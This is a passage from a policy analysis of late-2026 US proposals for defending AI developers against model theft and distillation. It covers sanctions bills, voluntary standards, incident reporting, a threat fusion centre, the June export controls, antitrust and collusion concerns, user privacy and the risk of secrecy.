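Three other bills would give the government or its suppliers more to do. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have officials identify and sanction foreign organisations that copy American models. The State Department can already impose sanctions over stolen trade secrets, and did so in October 2026 against Zhisuan, the company Linwei Ding founded, separately from Ding's criminal trial. But trade-secret law fits distillation poorly, and a law written for model copying would avoid the argument over whether distillation is covered.

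Sanctions would depend on identifying the culprits correctly, and most of the evidence is in developers' logs, so the government would need the companies' help before it could act. The accused would also want to see proof. The September warning listed GPT-5 as a source for a DeepSeek model that came out months before GPT-5 did. Such an error would be more serious in a sanctions order than in a warning, because an order can cut a company off from banks and suppliers without a trial.

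The AI Cyber Defense Act relies on voluntary standards. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 2026) describes legislation of this kind, under which the government would produce guidance against foreign distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence. Voluntary standards cost little and give smaller developers a starting point. They could also make a vague promise of "appropriate" security easier to check if companies agree to follow them, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

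The fourth bill, S. 5601, would require large Pentagon suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours. Like RAND's third model, it relies on the government's position as a customer, so it would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon, however valuable its model weights. As with reports under the EU Code, other developers would benefit only if officials used the reports to warn them quickly.

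Broader AI bills also cover some of this work. Cybersecurity Dive described a House bill that would have the Government Accountability Office audit the protection of model weights, so that Congress would not have to rely on developers' own accounts of their security. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

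### Where the bills stood in December

All four bills were still pending in early December 2026. Any that do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could reintroduce them in the next Congress, with new committee leaders and different priorities.

The annual defence bill was a possible faster route for the Schiff–Banks bill. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a similar report from Bloomberg, which relied on one unnamed person. Neither report shows that the exemption will survive. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents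 of a defence bill, including new restrictions on chip exports to China.

The September argument about slowing down AI has probably made the exemption harder to pass. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Permission to exchange the addresses of suspected distillers is a much smaller request, but the Schiff–Banks bill combines the two. A bill limited to threat information would give opponents less to object to, but it would not protect staggered releases.

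### A fusion centre

Another proposal would create an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres became common in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, when states set up offices to combine reports from police forces and intelligence agencies. A centre for AI would combine evidence from developers, cloud providers and government.

Putting security-cleared analysts from the companies and the agencies in one office could speed up the slowest part of the Larch example, which was getting the warning to the intelligence agency that knew who was paying the reseller. The analysts could link the warning to the payer in an afternoon. They could also tell Larch which details to look for without revealing how the agency got its information.

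The centre would collect the most sensitive evidence from every developer, so it would need protection at least as good as theirs. A spy who got a job there could learn which developers had noticed which attacks. The centre might hold less sensitive data if developers kept their own customer records and answered specific questions from it, such as whether they had seen a particular coded phone number.

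A government-run centre would also do little for a developer that fears its own government. A company may hesitate to share an unfinished investigation with officials who can fine it, publish its mistakes or restrict its products.

### The 18 days in June

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and its more constrained Fable model because it was concerned about their abilities. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. Export controls limit who can receive a product or technology abroad. In AI, governments have more often applied them to the chips used to train models than to the models themselves.

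The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic had already restricted access to an earlier version of Mythos because the model was good at finding software flaws, and distillation could have spread that ability to people Anthropic would never have approved. It would have been hard to defend officials who learned of such a danger and did nothing.

But controls of this kind mainly affect customers who are honest about where they are. A distiller that uses false names and a reseller's servers is already hiding its identity. The White House said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable. If that is right, neither Anthropic's precautions nor the controls prevented it.

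The episode also gives developers a reason to be less open. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects a worrying result to interrupt its foreign sales may hand over a model later, limit the tests or describe the findings more guardedly. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer has done this. The incentive would exist even if the controls were justified, because the company would lose the sales either way.

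Governments could reduce the damage by saying in advance how they may use what a company tells them. The FMF's members accept such limits on the information they share with one another. The Schiff–Banks bill offers a small example. The Justice Department could use a notice of a coordinated delay only to decide whether to ask a court to stop the delay. For model tests, the government could publish in advance which results would lead it to consider export controls, and give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. It would have to keep the power to act at once in an emergency, so companies could never be entirely sure that it would follow these rules.

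### Collusion and small firms

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for an antitrust exemption. He compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat, because large developers could use both to keep out challengers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported the same worry among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. For instance, leading developers could agree that nobody should release a model without a test that only they could afford.

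The objection has some historical support. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about coordinated AI slowdowns. One pointed to a long record of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one stressed that replies to companies' requests should be prompt. Their answers are less relevant to sharing evidence of attacks, because the question was about slowdowns.

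Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill reply that it has safeguards against collusion. Companies would have to prove their motives and limit how their staff could use what they learned. The bill would not protect price-fixing, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it was likely to increase the risks overall. Just Security's contributors think abuse would be highly unlikely, but they are not neutral, since they advised the bill's sponsors and had worked on an earlier proposal. Their case is convincing for exchanges of technical information but weaker for coordinated delays, because a company behind its rivals has a commercial reason to want everyone to wait, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that motive from concern about safety.

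Some delays may still be justified. Under a voluntary scheme, developers give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. A developer that offered 90 days would fall two months behind any rival that kept to 30. If all developers agreed on 90 days, none would lose ground, and the government would have three times as long to look for dangers.

Small developers might gain from the bill, because it would protect any company and they can least afford lawyers to study each exchange. But the bill would not require the FMF to admit a start-up or send it a warning. Congress could make the exemption conditional, for example by requiring a group to pass urgent indicators to any developer with the same weakness. The group could withhold anything that would help a careless recipient do harm, such as a working jailbreak.

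Compulsory standards would be harder on small firms. Mitch and colleagues found that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for defence work as a serious barrier, and that some give up the work. RAND's tiers would exempt small firms from the strictest duties unless they train very powerful models. That exception is justified because a thief who steals such a model gets the same file whatever the company's size.

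### Users' data

A larger exchange of account records would expose more innocent people, because developers look for distillers among customers who may have told a chatbot about an illness, a lawsuit or an unreleased product. Also, if one company wrongly marks a customer as a distiller and five others act on the mark, the customer may lose access to every leading model without knowing who made the accusation.

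Companies can do much of this work without sharing customers' conversations or names. They can compare coded prompts and coded phone numbers, and pass on the timing and origin of traffic. But an employee who obtained the secret key used to make the codes could recover a phone number by trying every possible number. A safer scheme would delete unmatched records after a few weeks, require each company to check the evidence before closing an account, and give customers a way to appeal.

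Unlike the 2015 Act, the Schiff–Banks bill has no rule on removing unrelated personal information. It limits how recipients may use information, which would stop a sales team from using a rival's customer list but would not stop its firm from receiving unnecessary data. Congress could copy the older rule into the new bill without making it harder to report an attack.

### Secrecy as an excuse

Helen Toner has warned that developers could use secrecy to withhold information about safety, a danger that better security would make worse. A developer that limits which staff can see its research, to protect an unpublished training method from spies, can use the same limits to hide a worrying test result from the public. Staff may also find it harder to raise the alarm, since an engineer with access to only one project may never learn that another team has ignored a warning.

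The proposals to share more information would not necessarily inform the public. A private warning inside the FMF improves its members' defences, but nobody else learns that anything went wrong. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the public could not use freedom-of-information law to read the notices companies sent to the Justice Department. If several developers postponed a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, people outside the companies and the department might not find out that such a model existed.

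Much of this secrecy is legitimate. A published list of weaknesses would help attackers, and companies will not report suspicions if they expect them to reach the press. But outsiders mostly need information that is of little use to an attacker: what a model can do, whether somebody has stolen it, how many serious incidents a developer had in a year, and whether an independent inspector found its defences adequate. An attacker gains more from knowing the position of a sensor, the name of a guard or the rule that triggers an alarm.

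Under RAND's strictest model, developers would give the regulator details of their security weaknesses, and the regulator would publish an annual summary of common weaknesses without naming the companies. It would, however, name any developer that failed to comply. Employees could report violations in confidence, with legal protection against retaliation, so a company could not be sure that restricting information among its staff would keep a dangerous failure secret.

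A regulator with these powers could still withhold too much information, particularly if it had overlooked a problem or feared embarrassing an important supplier. Congress could require the regulator to publish a short account of each serious incident after a fixed delay, such as six months, unless the regulator explained to an independent reviewer why the details still needed protection. After six months, most network addresses from the incident would be out of date, and the public would still have time to ask what the developer had changed.
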